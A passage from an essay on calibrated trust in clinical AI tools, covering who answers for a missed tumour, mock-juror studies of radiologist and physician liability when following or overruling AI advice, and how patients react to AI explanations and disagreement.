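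Kerasidou and colleagues cite care.data, an English scheme from 2013 to reuse patients' medical records for research and other purposes. It collapsed amid public concern about privacy and commercial use. They argue that such concerns should be addressed through binding law, because voluntary ethics codes have done little to change what technology professionals do. If they are right, health authorities should stop campaigning for public trust in AI and work on regulation and accountability.

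This view fits the working definition best. A radiologist can have calibrated confidence in a flag from diagnostic software while trusting the colleagues who test it to tell her when the software's performance declines. A wrong flag would be bad luck, but she would have reason to feel betrayed if her colleagues hid a bad test result.

### Evidence that no single user can collect

Another objection is that the definition requires too much of individual users, who can't observe how reliable a system is. If 1% of patients have a tumour, a radiologist who reads 5,000 screening scans a year sees about 50 tumours. To support a claim that the system misses fewer than 1% of them, she would need to see it catch 300 in a row, which would take six years. The vendor would probably update the software several times in that period.

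The definition requires only that the radiologist's confidence match the software's error rate. She doesn't have to measure that rate herself, because somebody else can supply it, so the objection doesn't succeed. For example, a hospital with 12 radiologists like her would see 300 tumours in six months, though it would have to wait longer to learn which ones the software had missed.

In *Trust in Clinical AI*, Browne, Bakker and colleagues (2022) argue that calibrating trust should involve the whole process of developing, testing and monitoring a tool. The team behind Sepsis Watch, a tool that warns of sepsis, trained nurses during the first two weeks of its pilot and met monthly with emergency department leaders. Pathologists in another study wanted to know how much training data a system had and how varied the cases were, which for them was like asking where a colleague had trained.

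Their recommendation of a "clinical champion", a doctor who promotes the tool within the hospital, needs more caution. A champion can raise trust whether or not that trust is warranted, so the hospital should have someone else decide whether the tool has passed its tests. Three of the five researchers worked at Philips, which sells medical technology and benefits when hospitals adopt it.

The radiologist still has to know which patients the tool is for and notice facts it doesn't take into account, such as an operation or an unusual medicine. It is reasonable to ask this of her if the hospital tells her the tool's limits and gives her enough time for each scan.

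### Who answers for a missed tumour

Suppose the software fails to flag a tumour in a patient who has had lung surgery, and the radiologist clears the patient. Who is to blame depends on what each party knew and did:

- The developer is mainly responsible if its tests showed poor results after lung surgery and it left them out of the documentation.
- The hospital is mainly responsible if the developer disclosed the problem and the hospital never told its radiologists.
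- The radiologist is mainly responsible if she knew about the problem and still treated the absence of a flag as an all-clear. The hospital shares the blame if it gave her too many scans to read properly.
- Perhaps nobody is at fault, if all of them did their jobs and this was one of the misses that the tool's known error rate predicts. The patient is still owed an explanation, and there is a good case for compensation.

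The law may divide responsibility differently. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a 2025 review, reports that traditional doctrine puts liability on clinicians, and that opaque software makes it harder to establish what caused an error. Kerasidou and colleagues cite legal scholars who found that English law seemed to protect technology companies while holding clinicians responsible for defects in the AI they used. Radiologists disagree about who should be legally responsible. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI's harmful errors, and another 41% wanted radiologists and manufacturers to share it.

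Putting all the liability on the clinician gives the developer, who is best placed to fix the software, less reason to look for its errors. But if the developer bore all of it, the clinician would have less reason to check the software's output. Sharing liability according to what each party could have known and prevented seems better than either, although courts would need good records to apportion it.

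### How fear of blame changes reliance

Some legal scholars expected malpractice law to discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, because the law tends to favour standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on 2,000 American adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with new participants in the United States and Germany.

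Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and her doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. The table shows the average ratings from 1,202 American laypeople.

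| Dose the doctor gave | The AI had recommended this dose | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The doctors in each row gave the same treatment, and the one whose treatment matched the AI's recommendation scored about 0.4 points higher. Doctors who gave the standard dose scored about 0.3 points higher than those who didn't. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, these two effects roughly cancelled out, so participants judged the doctor about the same whether she accepted the advice (5.16) or rejected it (5.03).

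The study also included 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. These physicians gave an average rating of 6.03 to a doctor who accepted standard advice and 5.31 to one who rejected it. Part of that gap may reflect the unusual dose, since a doctor who rejects standard advice also departs from standard care. All the ratings come from a single story in which the patient was always harmed.

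Radiologists face a similar problem when they disagree with an AI about a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a randomised study by Bernstein and colleagues (2025) in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two hypothetical lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain.

| What the jurors learned about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
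|---|---|
| Nothing, as the case involved no AI | Just over 56% |
| It had also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It had also missed the bleed, and a stated share of its all-clears are wrong | About a third |
| It had found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The jurors had some reason to be harsher when the AI had found the bleed, because that suggests the bleed was visible. But jurors see only the case that ended in a lawsuit, and these jurors judged the radiologist by the outcome rather than by what she knew. If eleven of every twelve flags from a tool are false, a radiologist who dismisses a flag is usually right, and nobody sues her over the eleven healthy patients.

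Fear of such verdicts could distort a radiologist's decisions even if her confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose again that a missed tumour is 20 times as bad as a needless scan, which puts her threshold at 4.8%. If she also weights each miss by her chance of losing in court relative to a case without AI, the ratio rises to about 27 when the AI has flagged the scan, which lowers her threshold to 3.6%. When the AI hasn't flagged it, the ratio falls to about 18 and her threshold rises to 5.3%.

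She would then order a needless scan for a flagged patient with a 4% chance of a tumour, and skip a worthwhile one for an unflagged patient with a 5% chance. In both cases, fear of blame makes her follow the AI when she should overrule it. The real effect could be larger or smaller, since these were mock jurors and few errors lead to a lawsuit.

Telling jurors about error rates made them more lenient towards radiologists, which gives hospitals another reason to measure those rates. Hospitals may also be able to protect radiologists by having them read each scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. In a 2026 follow-up by Bernstein's team, 74 of 140 mock jurors (53%) found against a radiologist who had done this, compared with 106 of 142 (75%) when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result, according to the healthcare news site AJMC (2026). Nobody knows whether reading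 twice also helps when the AI misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

### What patients are told

Patients bear most of the risk, but they usually can't calibrate their confidence in an AI tool. They rarely see its test results and may not know that a doctor has used it.

Some patients do want the evidence. *Trust criteria for artificial intelligence in health* (Kostick-Quenet, Lang and colleagues, 2023) analysed interviews with 18 patients, 14 physicians and six nurse coordinators about a planned tool for predicting survival with an implanted heart pump. Patients and physicians mainly wanted to know whether the predictions were accurate and whether the training data came from relevant patients. The paper concludes that patients don't trust a tool just because their doctors endorse it, and links this to a "right to know" whether AI plays a part in one's care. But 17 of the 18 patients already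 had the pump, so they had thought about such decisions more than most people.

The patients interviewed for *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* trusted AI because they had good experiences with healthcare staff, respected professional expertise and knew that staff remained accountable. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who shares Hatherley's concern, since the patients' trust in staff seems to have extended to the technology without being replaced by it. It also means that a hospital could lose this trust by using a bad tool.

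An AI's explanations may not help patients judge it. Columbia DBMI reports a study in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI that explained its assessments of skin conditions. A persuasive explanation made laypeople more likely to trust the assessment whether or not it was right. It would be more useful to tell patients what the AI did, how often it is right for people like them, and who made the final decision, especially when no doctor has looked at their scan.

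Telling patients about an AI's opinion can also change what they think of the doctor. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Disagrees*, gave 135 American adults an online stress-management session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment, and offered to consult an AI assistant, which then agreed or disagreed. Participants found the recommendation more credible when the assistant agreed, but disagreement made the medical situation seem more uncertain, which reduced their trust in the doctor.

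The published abstract reports that agreement also made the doctor seem lazier, while Penn State's press release, *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, attributes this effect to disagreement. The laziness finding is best left aside until someone resolves this conflict. The "doctor" was also a chatbot that participants had just met, so the results may not apply to a doctor a patient has known for years.

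A patient who becomes less sure after hearing that an AI disagrees with their doctor may be reacting reasonably. If the AI is usually right, its disagreement is a reason to doubt the doctor. According to Penn State, disagreement created the most uncertainty among people who believed machines are more accurate than humans. A doctor could help them by telling them how accurate the AI has actually been.

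Chen suggests a gentler approach, where the doctor says that one of her tools has highlighted a few points worth exploring. This may protect the patient's trust in her, but it hides that an AI reached a different conclusion, and the patient may resent this if they find out later. Chen's co-author Sundar recommends explaining why the AI might be wrong, for example because its data came mostly from white Western patients and this patient is not Western. This is better, provided the doctor has checked that the explanation is true of her tool. Otherwise she could use it to dismiss a correct warning.
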